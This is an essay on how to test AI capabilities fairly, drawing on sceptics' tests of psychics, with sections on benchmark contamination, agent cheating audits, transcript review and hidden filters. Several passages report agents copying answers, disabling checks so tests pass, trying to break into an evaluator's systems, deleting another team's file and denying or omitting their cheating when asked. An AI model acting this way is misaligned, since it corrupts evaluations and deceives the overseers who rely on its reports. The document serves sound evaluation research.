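AI testers can do the same with a human operator. Suppose the maker of Tern, the invented coding agent, insists that one of its engineers sit with the system during a test, solely to restart it if it crashes. The testers prepare two versions of a shop's checkout program that give the same error message, but one has a fault in its currency code and the other in its date code. The engineer studies one version beforehand, and Tern receives either that version or the other. If Tern keeps repairing the date code when only the engineer's version has a fault there, the repairs are coming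 from the engineer. The engineer should agree in advance that some of the versions will not match, without knowing which.

This design catches an operator who passes on an answer but can miss one who contributes judgement. When OpenAI's staff suggested that a model retry strategies that had looked promising on the First Proof problems, they may have helped a great deal without knowing the answer. To measure that kind of help, testers have to compare runs with and without the operator, or use an operator who cannot judge the work.

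### Swapping one part at a time

Most AI systems have more than two possible sources of success. Tern's repair might come from the model, from the scaffold or from a hint, such as the name of the file with the bug. Testers can separate these by *substitution*, which means swapping or removing one part, leaving the others unchanged and running the same tasks again.

Suppose a laboratory gives Tern the same 200 bugs in eight different set-ups. It tests Tern's usual model and a much weaker one. Each model runs with Tern's own scaffold and with a plain one that only lets it open files, edit them and run the program. The laboratory tries all of these with and without the hint. These are the (invented) shares of bugs fixed:

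| Model | Plain scaffold, no hint | Tern's scaffold, no hint | Plain scaffold, hint | Tern's scaffold, hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 20% | 42% | 45% | 60% |
| Weak | 4% | 10% | 30% | 52% |

With Tern's scaffold, the strong model is 32 points ahead of the weak one without the hint, but only eight points ahead with it. The models therefore differ mostly in how well they find the bug, and the hint gives them its location. A video of Tern fixing a bug in a file that the programmer had named would be poor evidence that Tern contained a strong model.

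Without a hint, Tern's scaffold adds 22 points to the strong model's score but only six to the weak model's. Someone who tested the scaffold only with the weak model would conclude that it was nearly useless.

This also means that no single number describes what a part contributes. The score rises by 56 points from the worst set-up to the best. If the laboratory adds the scaffold first, then the hint and then the strong model, the gains are 6, 42 and 8 points. If it adds the strong model first, then the scaffold and then the hint, the gains are 16, 22 and 18. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit in game theory, averages each part's gain over every possible order. It gives the hint about 26 points, the model 16 and the scaffold 14. But the average doesn't show how much the parts depend on each other, so the full table is more useful.

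Small differences in such a table may be noise. If each score came from a separate random sample of 200 bugs, the standard error of the eight-point gap would be about five points. Using the same bugs for every score usually makes the comparison more precise.

The laboratory could also give a false hint by naming a file that has nothing wrong with it, much like the test with mismatched pictures. A model that "repairs" this file is following the hint. Finding the real fault despite the hint would show that the model can locate it without help, which success with a correct hint would not show.

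A swap can change more than the tester intended. Melanie Mitchell's talk *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives an example from research on babies. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a puppet trying to climb a hill. They preferred a second puppet that pushed it up to a third that pushed it down, which suggested that they liked helpful behaviour. Another group noticed that the climber bounced happily at the top after being helped. When these researchers moved the bouncing to other scenes, the infants' choices followed the bouncing instead of the helping. The first study's lead author replied that the new scenes might have made it harder for infants to see that the climber was trying to get up. (In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for helpers at all.)

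When testers move a weaker model into a scaffold that engineers tuned for a stronger one, the model may score badly because the instructions do not suit it. A fair comparison therefore needs some effort to adapt the scaffold to each model.

### When the help belongs in the claim

Tern's maker could reply that customers never use the model without the scaffold. That is a good answer to the charge that the 42% score is fake, as long as the claim names both the model and the scaffold. But the maker should not imply that another company that licenses the model will get the same result.

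A claim about a model's ability can also include a hint. Programmers often know which file is broken, so the 60% figure is the relevant one for them. But a tester may know the location only because someone has already fixed the bug. Evaluators can check whether an ordinary user could have given the hint before anyone knew the answer.

In a 2026 dispute about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, critics argued that much smaller models could find the same flaws if shown the relevant code. That may be true, but the smaller models would then have a hint that Mythos Preview did not have. To learn how the models differ, testers would have to run each one on both the whole programs and the selected passages.

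They would also have to show the small models code with no flaw, such as the same passage after the repair. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which has a serious flaw. A small model that detects the flaw 90% of the time but also flags 5% of sound functions would probably find the flaw, but it would also produce about 500 false alarms. Someone who showed it only the flawed function would see none of those false alarms.

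The critics still have a reasonable argument. A scaffold could show a small model every function in turn and automatically test each alarm, and this system might find many flaws cheaply. If so, part of the success in finding flaws would be due to the search procedure, and Mythos Preview's advantage would be smaller than it looks. Mythos Preview also received a hint if its own scaffold picked out promising files. To settle this, someone has to run the small system from start to finish on whole programs, because success on passages chosen afterwards is not enough evidence.

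### Evidence that a model worked alone

Testers can't always rerun a performance with parts of the setup changed, especially when it was a single discovery, so they then depend on records of how it happened. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents one such discovery. The company says an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions, each with three ways to satisfy it, can all hold at once. Many computer scientists had assumed that any method of solving it would need exponential time.

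The algorithm works, but as with any mathematical result, that does not establish who thought of it. These records would help to rule out other histories:

| Another way it could have happened | Record that would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| A researcher gave the model the key idea | Every prompt, file and message the model received, from the start of the project and not just from the successful run |
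| Researchers restarted the model from the most promising partial results | A list of all runs, including what each one started from and who stopped it |
| The model read the idea somewhere | The pages and files it opened, and a search of its training data for the idea |
| Someone tidied the log afterwards | A digital fingerprint of the log, deposited with an outsider on the day |

OpenAI released its own result on 3-SAT on 26 October, so an outsider's copy of a log from 16 October would show that the Claude model had not taken its result from OpenAI's paper.

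"No human input" also needs a definition, since somebody started the run. A person who asks a model to find a fast algorithm, when most experts expect that none exists, has already told it which answer to look for. A sensible definition might allow such a small hint, but readers should be able to see the prompt's exact wording, who decided which part of the work was the "core", and who did the rest.

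Outsiders could then give the same opening prompt to the same version of the model, without web access. If the model found the algorithm again, that would be strong evidence that it could do so unaided. Failure would be weaker evidence that it couldn't, because a model with a 5% chance of success on each run would fail all ten of ten new runs about 60% of the time. A later version would not be suitable for this test, because its training data might include the published algorithm.

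### Shortcuts that the system finds itself

An agent can also help itself by looking up the answer or exploiting a weakness in the scoring. In their July 2026 audit of agent benchmarks, Shao and colleagues ask of each suspicious run whether the test *exposed* a shortcut, whether the agent *exploited* it, and whether the resulting score *misled* by giving credit for an ability the agent had not used.

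For the sorting-network task, in which an agent got full marks for handing in a published answer, all three answers are yes.

In another task from the same benchmark, AutoLab, the agent had to write a fast program for joining two tables of data. The expected results were in a folder it could read, so it could have returned them instantly, but it wrote a real program instead. Its score is therefore valid, although the task still needs to be fixed.

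The three questions also help in interpreting the audit's headline figures. The audit examined 2,385 records of agents at work, from 15 benchmarks, and reports exposures and cheating in 24 of AutoLab's 36 tasks. That count includes the table-joining task, where the agent did nothing wrong, so it is the number of tasks with an available shortcut, not a cheating rate.

The other high figure, for Frontier Science, is more worrying. The benchmark's research problems come from published papers, and agents could search the web while working on them. The score was misleading in 331 of the 494 successful runs the team examined (67%), mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied from it. Runs that closely matched the paper scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.40 for the others. Finding the right paper is a useful skill, but the benchmark was meant to measure whether agents could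 work out the answers themselves.

Most of the other benchmarks did much better. None had a rate of misleading runs above 22%, even though the team had deliberately picked suspicious runs for several of them. Five had no misleading runs.

A score can be misleading even when the agent does nothing clever. In one case, an agent asked to summarise a book chapter read the chapter and stopped, and the scorer gave its empty file full marks. Shao and colleagues also built examples of shortcuts that look like good work. In one, a program ran several times on the same data as a warm-up, so it stored the answers and looked them up once timing began. In another, the task was to work out which variables cause which, and the data always listed causes before their effects. An agent that relied on this order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639. A reviewer who did not know how the test produced its data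 would see nothing wrong in the submitted code.

### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

A model can take a shortcut on a benchmark if the answers were in its training data. This was one of two reasons OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The benchmark consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, and a model solves one if its fix passes tests it cannot see. But the bugs, the discussions of them and the original fixes are public.

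OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" option that the task description did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that later versions of the software might have such an option.

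OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models for anything they had memorized about each task, with up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

GPT-5 had the answers during this exercise, so it could have given them away, like the questioners who unknowingly cued Clever Hans. OpenAI therefore used another model to check, in each serious case, that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Including some interrogators who had never seen the answers would have been a stricter check.

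The benchmark's other fault made models look worse. OpenAI took 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%, or about 16% of the whole benchmark), usually tests that rejected correct repairs or required something missing from the task description. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Near that ceiling, remembering what the hidden tests check for may raise a model's score more than better programming would.

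OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the new benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, flagged 200 tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 249.

The best models scored 80.3%, passing about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered unstated requirements. OpenAI's figures don't show how often each happened.

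Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks without identifying the faulty tasks. He wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be especially useful because a model that does well only on the leaked tasks would score much lower on the cleaner subset.

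Testers can also change the tasks so that memory helps less. Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis gave OpenAI's GPT-3 and some later models puzzles about strings of letters, then repeated them with the alphabet in a new order. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Those models are now very old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The method still works, because a model that solves both versions equally well is unlikely to be relying on remembered answers.

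### How often do agents cheat?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across its 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

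These differences are too large to ignore, but subtracting the cheating rate from a capability score doesn't correct it. A run in which the agent cheated might have failed anyway, or the agent might have been able to succeed honestly. Gray Swan also counts behaviour that has little to do with faking an ability. In one example from Faisal's article, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent that rarely cheats in these 25 scenarios could also still find a leaked answer in another benchmark.

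The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a narrower range in July 2026, when it tested the hacking skills of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models had to find a hidden code by breaking into a simulated system, within set rules. According to the Chinese-language report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%. These figures include both failed and successful attempts, so they are not comparable with Gray Swan's.

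AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes one task that was impossible because of a mistake in its set-up. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

### What a transcript can reveal

AISI found most of these cases by reviewing *transcripts*, which record an agent's messages, its actions and their results. Transcript review reveals a shortcut only if the transcript shows it and the reviewer recognises it.

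Transcripts are long, so evaluators increasingly have AI models read them first. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, gives each transcript to three AI reviewers and averages their confidence that the agent cheated. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, having people check what they flag, and refining the instructions. The reviewers became much more reliable when CAISI told them how the task was meant to be solved, because they could then spot when an agent had succeeded in a different way.

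The method has caught clear cases of cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes passed by disabling a check that reported the bug instead of fixing it. This kind of cheating affected five of 498 tasks, so it could have raised the model's score by about one percentage point at most. In other tests, GPT-5 found published solutions online and copied out the hidden code. CAISI confirmed each reported case of successful cheating by hand but warns that its tool may have missed others.

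AI reviewers can also flag honest runs as cheating. Shao and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 53 runs from Frontier Science. The judge flagged 29 of the 38 runs that had copied from a source and two of the 12 honest ones. Copied runs made up 94% of those it flagged, but they also made up most of the sample, and the share would be lower where copying was rarer. If only 50 of 1,000 runs on another benchmark involved a shortcut, the same error rates would produce about 38 correct flags and 158 false ones. Twelve honest runs are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, but a person needs to check the flagged runs before anyone publishes a cheating rate.

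An agent's own account is not a reliable way to tell whether it cheated. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

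Some shortcuts leave almost no trace. A model that remembers an answer from training can write it down without opening any files, and Shao and colleagues' judge flagged none of the three runs in which this happened. GPT-5.2's remark about the "edit_only" option left a trace only by chance.

Evaluators can measure how much reviewers miss by planting shortcuts in the tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to a well-known set of programming tasks so that software can tell for certain when an agent has used one. Evaluators could run their usual transcript review on the same runs and count how many of the known cases it finds. The result would apply only to shortcuts like the planted ones, and reviewers might still miss a kind that nobody had thought of.

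Blocking shortcuts is therefore better where practical. CAISI now runs its coding tests without internet access, and it recommends keeping scoring files out of the agent's reach and deleting old project records that contain the answer. For timed programs, Shao and colleagues recommend using fresh, secret data in every trial. Barriers can also block things an agent would legitimately need in real work, so CAISI still lets agents in its hacking tests install software and visit approved sites.

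When reviewers find that an agent took a shortcut, the evaluator has to decide how to score the run. Suppose an agent passes 100 of 200 tasks, but used a shortcut in 30 of those passes. Its score is 50% if the 30 runs count as successes, 35% if they count as failures and 41% if they are left out. Counting them as failures is a reasonable penalty for breaking the rules, but it understates the agent's ability if the agent could have solved some of those tasks without a shortcut. The evaluator can check by closing the shortcuts and running the 30 tasks again. If the agent then solves 20 of them, its score without shortcuts is 45%.

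## Can strict controls hide a real ability?

A control that blocks cheating can also block legitimate work. For example, an agent without internet access may fail a task it could do in ordinary use. People who claimed psychic powers often made a similar complaint about sceptics' controls. The complaint looked like an excuse in those tests, but it is often true of AI, which makes it the best objection to borrowing methods from tests of psychics.

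Steven Novella ran several preliminary tests for the million-dollar prize that Randi offered for proof of a paranormal power. In *Randi vs The Psychics* (2020), he quotes a typical complaint. A believer in extrasensory perception had tested a "psi-gifted" student in 2005 and found a statistically significant effect. In 2006 two students were tested with sceptics present, and the effect was not significant. The believer said the sceptics had changed the conditions, making the students feel "uneasy under strong control", and that such feelings weaken psychic powers.

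Nerves can spoil a real performance, as when a pianist plays for examiners, so a real ability could fade under strict controls. But a trick that those controls prevent would also succeed in loose tests and fail in strict ones. This pattern therefore can't favour either explanation, however many tests show it.

With AI, testers can often measure how much the conditions matter. A better scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from about 33% to 62% on the same benchmark of software bugs. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of web search by giving five agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 without web search and 49 with it.

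That gain may be luck, since each agent tried the problems only once under each condition. Astra solved three extra problems with search and lost none. If search made no difference, all three differences would still favour it about one time in eight. Another model, GLM 5.3, did worse with search, solving 21 problems instead of 26, largely because an early sign error spread through a set of linked problems. The clearest failure caused by test conditions was on a single problem, where Anthropic's Opus 5.5 kept reaching its limit on output length and produced no valid answer, though it solved the same problem in its other run.

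### Telling an explanation from an excuse

A developer who blames the prompt after a failure may be right, but so far has offered no more evidence than a psychic who blames the controls. The explanation becomes testable only if the claimant states, before the test, which conditions the ability needs. Those conditions also must not bring back the rival explanation that the control was meant to rule out. Wiseman notes that a fake can exploit the conditions a psychic apparently needs.

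Testers can often meet a claimant's need in a safer way:

| Request | What it could let back in | What the testers can offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A psychic wants to touch the box that hides the target | Peeking | A locked outer case that the psychic may touch |
| A psychic wants friendly company | Signals from an accomplice | Friendly people whom the testers choose and who don't know the target |
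| A developer wants five times the computing budget | Nothing, if the claim states the budget | The larger budget |
| A developer wants web search | Copying a published answer | Unpublished problems, or a saved copy of the web from before the answers appeared |
| A developer wants its own engineer at the keyboard | The engineer's ideas | Instructions that the engineer writes before seeing the tasks |

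Both sides can settle these requests in their written agreement. Testers can also check a complaint before the real trials begin. Most applicants for Randi's prize were dowsers, who search for water or hidden objects with a rod or similar tool. A tester could let a dowser walk over a pipe in plain view, with the sceptics and cameras present. If the rod dips there but not over buried pipes, the sceptics' presence probably doesn't explain the failure. An AI developer can likewise run practice tasks on the testers' machines and confirm that everything works.

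The developer should also use practice tasks to choose the prompt, then freeze it. Picking the best of many prompts on the test questions would inflate the score through luck, just as picking the best of many model versions would.

Some developers would prefer a low score on tests for dangerous abilities, so they have little reason to look hard for the best prompt. Outsiders should therefore do some of the elicitation in these tests.

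### The doctor who read record grooves

Even an ability that sounds absurd can survive strict controls if it is real. Arthur Lintgen, a doctor in Pennsylvania, said he could identify classical music by looking at the grooves of a record. Randi strongly doubted it, but Lintgen passed his test in about 1981.

According to Seckel (1987), in *The Man Who Could Read the Grooves*, Lintgen named his limits beforehand. He needed fully orchestrated music from roughly Beethoven onwards, and he could not identify speech or the work of little-known modern composers. Randi covered the labels and the identifying numbers on the records, slipped them into plain jackets and had an aide shuffle them. He gave Lintgen no list of titles and no hints. He also mixed in some records to catch out a guesser, including two different recordings of Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, an Alice Cooper album and a spoken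 record called *So You Want to be a Magician?*

Lintgen identified every classical recording. He noticed that the recording of Beethoven's Sixth Symphony seemed to have an extra movement, and correctly guessed that the addition was the *Prometheus* overture. He called the Alice Cooper album "gibberish" and said that the spoken record was not instrumental music. Randi (1982) wrote in *Clearing the Air about Psi* that Lintgen made no excuses and did not try to get round the security. Randi said he had no difficulty accepting the ability.

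Time's *A Philadelphia physician has, and his secret is in the groove* explains that on a record, quiet passages look dark, loud ones look silvery and percussion leaves tiny jagged marks. Lintgen matched these patterns, and the lengths of the movements, with what he knew about music. He also told Randi that one orchestra was German. The record had Deutsche Grammophon's upturned edge and looked like a digital recording, and he knew the label had so far made digital recordings only with German orchestras.

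The test worked because Randi hid the labels and left the grooves visible. If he had put the records in opaque bags, he would have ruled out more forms of cheating, but Lintgen would have failed. A control has to block other sources of the answer without blocking the one the claimed ability uses.

Lintgen also had successes that were not evidence of his ability. Seckel tells how a dentist who wanted to impress a patient once held up an unmarked record for Lintgen to identify. Without bothering to look, Lintgen correctly guessed Beethoven's Fifth, the piece people most often asked him to identify.

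### Could the test have detected the ability?

A failure is informative only if the test would probably have detected the ability if it were present. Testers can check this by including a *positive control*, a case known to have the ability, and seeing whether it passes. The share of positive controls that pass estimates the test's *sensitivity*, the chance that it detects an ability that is present.

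Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that Tern, the invented coding agent, can repair programs in COBOL, an old programming language. Tern then fails the laboratory's test. If a system without the ability would pass 5% of the time, the laboratory should now believe the following:

| Sensitivity of the test | Chance that Tern has the ability, after failing |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 5% |
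| 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 30% | 42% |

With a sensitivity of 30%, the failure has barely changed the odds.

To estimate the sensitivity, the laboratory could give the same tasks, tools and time limit to ten programmers who repair COBOL for a living. If only three pass, something is probably wrong with the test, such as a missing file or a faulty grader. If all ten pass, the sensitivity could still plausibly be as low as 74%, because a test with that sensitivity would pass all ten about 5% of the time. If the laboratory tested thirty programmers and all of them passed, that lower limit would rise to about 90%.

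An obstacle that stops an AI agent, such as a window that needs a mouse click, may not stop a person. The laboratory should therefore also test an AI system that already makes such repairs reliably. Researchers who tested psychics had no proven psychic to test in this way. Models can also deliberately underperform on a test. A positive control would not reveal this, because the test itself would be working properly.

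### Right answers marked wrong

Astra's score of 49 out of 50 was originally lower because Chandra and colleagues had marked several correct answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions, and Astra had been right in every such case. They don't report how many answers changed, so readers cannot work out the original score.

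Rechecking only the rejected answers can inflate a score, because a wrong answer that matches a wrong solution still counts as correct. The risk is small here because the problems had numerical answers that are hard to guess, so a match would usually require Astra and the physicist to make the same mistake.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports many more grading errors. Physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks and blamed the model for only 19 of them. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or solutions and 95 to the grader. In one problem, about a rope tied around some balls, the model gave the tension as *P*/(3√6) and the official solution was √6*P*/18. These are equal, but the grading software gave the model zero. Submitting the official answer in a different algebraic form, as a positive control, would have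 caught this.

The corrected scores need careful interpretation. On HLE-Physics, the physics questions from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% because the reviewers removed 86 of the 202 questions as faulty. The number of correct answers fell slightly, from the equivalent of about 96 to 91. The reviewers checked only questions on which every attempt in a separate run had failed, so any faulty questions that the model had "passed" stayed in.

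CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, gives better evidence of a hidden ability. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026) cited May's top CritPt score, 30.6%, to show that even the best models "don't get very far". The company Artificial Analysis later measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3%. Ansari and colleagues then tested that model on 56 of the problems without changing the wording, and it scored 82.6%. Even if it had scored zero on the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set.

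They think most of the gap comes from how the two groups graded the answers. They had no access to the official solutions and derived their own. But they also let the model use tools in a coding scaffold, so elicitation may have contributed. Grading the same answers both ways would show how much of the gap came from grading.

### Filters between the model and the tester

A commercial model can also fail a test because its provider has restricted it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its filters openly diverted many requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 would still answer requests about building advanced AI models, but less well, and Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". The methods included altering the prompt and steering the model's internal activity, according to the passage quoted in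 Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a 319-page document about the model, but users could not see when it applied. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor complained that evaluators could not tell whether the model had failed or a filter had blocked it. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but it could affect nearly all the requests sent by someone testing the model's skill at AI research.

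Anthropic changed course the next day. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company made the restriction visible but kept it in place, because it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on 11 June, explains that its apps now tell users when Opus answers instead. Software that connects directly to the model receives a refusal with a reason.

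When filters are visible, evaluators can count the blocked tasks but still have to decide how to score them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a test in which the company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.2% and ranked second when Opus answered the blocked questions, but scored 55.6% and ranked 94th when blocked questions counted as failures.

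Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail about the model's September successor to calculate a third score. On a benchmark called SRE Bench, a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks:

| How to treat those 195 tasks | Tasks solved | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the result with the fallback model's help | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| Count them as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
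| Leave them out | 28 of 67 | 42% |

Customers should expect about 22.9% with the fallback switched on and about 10.7% without it. The 42% is the best guide to what Fable 5.1 can do itself, but only on tasks the filters let through, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

A provider can also change its filters without changing the model's name. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June and later re-released it with a new cybersecurity filter. Mercor, which runs a benchmark of software work, then scored it at 54.8%, roughly ten points below the June result. Mercor attributes the drop to the filter, which also flags some harmless coding requests. Before each new test, evaluators can check for such changes by rerunning a few tasks that the model has reliably solved.

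## What should both sides agree before the test?

Arguments about whether a filter, prompt or control spoiled a test usually start once the result is known, when each side can see which answer would suit it. The claimant and the tester can settle most of these arguments before the test by both signing a written plan of what they will do.

Researchers can do part of this alone by preregistering a study. A full preregistration fixes the claim, method and analysis as well as the success criterion, in a dated copy that they cannot alter. But a critic can still say afterwards that the conditions were wrong. If the critic signs too, each item takes an excuse away from both sides:

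| Item | The claimant can no longer say | The tester can no longer say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | "It was never meant to do that" | "That isn't what I call fixing a bug" |
| Conditions | "The time limit was unfair" | "It only worked because it had web search" |
| Source of the tasks | "You picked the hard ones" | "You picked the easy ones" |
| Number of attempts | "That run was a warm-up" | "It had too many tries" |
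| Success threshold | "Three out of ten is still impressive" | "Nine out of ten could be luck" |
| Stopping rule | "It was about to improve" | "Let's carry on until it fails" |
| Publication of any outcome | "That was only an internal test" | "We never got round to writing it up" |

People can still make these excuses, but everyone else can check what they accepted before they knew the result.

The claim is often the hardest item to write. The IIG, an American sceptics' group, recounts that when Anita Ikonen wanted to try for its $50,000 prize, other sceptics persuaded her to narrow her claim to something simple that she was confident of demonstrating. Under the resulting protocol, IIG's *Phase 1*, six people sat with their backs to her, and she had to say which of them was missing a kidney, and on which side, correctly in three consecutive trials. By guessing, she would have a one-in-twelve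 chance in each trial, or one in 1,728 of getting all three right. The protocol also specified that she look from a line on the floor five feet behind the stools.

An open trial run, such as having a dowser walk over a visible pipe, can settle complaints about the conditions in advance. Skeptic's *The Wizards of Oz* describes how a sceptics' group called OZ tested a Mr Z, who felt bodily "signals" with his hands. He first examined nine people openly, while a member of the group noted where he felt a signal in each. He then agreed to repeat this blindfolded, with the same people passing silently under his hands in random order. The locations from the two rounds matched for two of the nine people.

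### Randi's million-dollar challenge

The best-known agreements of this kind governed James Randi's prize. Under the James Randi Educational Foundation's *Million Dollar Challenge* (2011) rules, both sides signed a protocol before the claimant took a preliminary test. Claimants who passed then took a formal test for the money. Randi also had claimants sign a statement before a test that they considered the conditions fair. If the negotiations deadlocked, the application ended and neither side took the blame, according to Psi Encyclopedia's *The One Million Dollar Paranormal Challenge*.

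A claimant had to beat odds of roughly 1,000 to 1 in the preliminary test and a million to one in the formal test. The Daily Grail's *The Myth of James Randi’s Million Dollar Challenge*, a critical article from 2008, gives these figures and objects to several other terms. Claimants paid their own expenses, let the foundation use all the data freely, and gave up the right to sue it, except to collect the prize. The rules also promised that the prize would stay open until somebody won it, yet Randi had just announced that it would close in 2010. (It was in fact still running in 2011.)

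### Ten readings by Patricia Putt

Patricia Putt, a British medium, took the preliminary test on 6 May 2009. The psychologists Richard Wiseman and Christopher French ran it. Putt wrote a description of each of ten women she did not know. The women wore graduation gowns and face masks so that she could not judge them by their clothes or expressions. Each woman then read all ten descriptions and chose the one that fitted her best. Putt and the foundation had agreed that five correct choices would count as a pass, as Skepticblog's *Putt’s mulligan* (2009) explains.

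None of the ten women chose her own reading. The Daily Grail's *Randi’s Million Dollar Challenge Fail* calls this "a pretty comprehensive fail", but if the women had chosen at random, all ten would be wrong about 35% of the time. The result is stronger evidence against a powerful ability, because if each woman had a 50% chance of recognising her reading, all ten would miss only about once in a thousand tests.

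The blog post *Testing Mrs Patricia Putts* (2009) objects that the experiment tested the sitters' ability to guess more than it tested Putt. A sitter might fail to recognise a good description of herself, and The Daily Grail suggests that a hostile sitter might deliberately choose the wrong reading. The testers could have checked for both problems by including a description of each sitter written by a friend and seeing whether the sitter picked it.

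Accounts also disagree about whether the women spoke. This matters because, according to Discover's *Tales of the Million Dollar Challenge*, Putt claimed she could learn about people from their voices. The Daily Grail says speaking was allowed and probably helped her a little, while the blog post says it was forbidden. A reader needs the signed protocol to know which version to believe.

Putt had accepted the gowns before the test. Afterward, some people discussing it on The Daily Grail wondered whether the fabric had blocked her powers. That was a reasonable concern, and if someone had raised it beforehand, the testers could have tried her with sitters in ordinary clothes behind a screen.

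### Why a prize is not a study

The pass mark of five correct out of ten was strict. Ten women choosing at random would reach it about once in 610 tests. A medium whose sitters could pick out their own readings 30% of the time, three times the chance rate, would still have only about a 15% chance of passing. A pass mark like this protects the foundation's money, but a fail is only weak evidence that the medium has no ability. Readers who want to know how strong an ability is need the score as well as the verdict.

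Parapsychologists mostly claim weak effects. In their *ganzfeld* experiments, a participant relaxes with halved table-tennis balls over the eyes and tries to sense which of four pictures someone elsewhere is looking at. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. A researcher quoted by The Daily Grail put the average at 32% and calculated that an experimenter would need 989 sessions to have a 99% chance of a result significant at the 0.005 level. For odds of a million to one, the same calculation gives about 2,000 sessions. A real effect can therefore still be proved at a stricter threshold, but running enough sessions can cost more than the prize is worth.

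The challenge had other weaknesses as a source of evidence. One applicant, Carina Landin, spent three years reaching a preliminary test, scored above chance but not by enough to pass, and then found that the testers had not followed the protocol. She was promised a new test. To catch such lapses, somebody needs to check that both sides keep to the agreement.

Sceptics also need to keep and publish their records. Randi told *Dog World* magazine that his foundation had tested claims of telepathy in dogs and "they fail". When the biologist Rupert Sheldrake asked for details, Randi eventually admitted that he had informally watched a friend's two dogs years earlier, and that the records were lost.

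The psychologist Ray Hyman, a leading critic of parapsychology, said that even a winner would not have convinced scientists, because they rely on replication rather than a single test. Hyman had already helped write rules for such replications.

### How parapsychology tightened its rules

In the early 1980s Hyman and the parapsychologist Charles Honorton disagreed in print about the ganzfeld experiments. In 1986 they published a joint communiqué in the *Journal of Parapsychology*. They agreed that selective reporting and multiple analyses could not reasonably explain the overall result, but still disagreed about whether it was evidence of psychic powers. They also agreed that the verdict should wait for new experiments by more investigators under stricter standards, and they set out those standards, including rules on accidental cues, randomisation, statistics and documentation.

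The communiqué did not end the dispute. People can agree on how to run an experiment and still disagree on how to combine the results of many. Honorton's later automated experiments produced a hit rate of about 32%, but in 1999 Julie Milton and Wiseman found no significant effect across 30 newer studies.

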